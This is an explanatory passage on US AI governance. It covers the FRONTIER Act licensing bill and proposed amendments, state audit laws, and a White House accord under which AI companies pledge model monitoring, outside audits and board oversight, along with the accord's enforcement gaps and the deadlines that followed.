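The licensing plan is still only a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would put a new under secretary in the Commerce Department in charge of licensing. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Trahan's office lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the bill's transparency and reporting rules. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the penalties alongside the U.S. attorney general.

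On 19 November Trahan outlined a stronger version. It would widen independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which would fix the main weakness of the June draft. It would also keep any state law that protected people better than the federal one, avoiding most of the gap Khan describes. Lau and colleagues report that it would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan hadn't released the full text by the end of November. The July bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January.

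Illinois's audit requirement is law, but its first audits are more than a year away. California also has new laws on auditors. The research-centre plan is still a proposal, and the embedded-evaluator pledges rest only on the companies' promises.

The most immediate change should come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess it independently, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the committee is supposed to enforce any fixes, but the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no formal means of enforcing the promises themselves.

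Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the accord does nothing to stop it from shopping for a lenient one. The accord also doesn't require the auditor to publish its findings. It says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks could raise antitrust concerns.

On 3 December administration officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates. According to CNA, the deadline for hiring auditors is 31 December and the deadline for minimum internal standards is 31 January. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.
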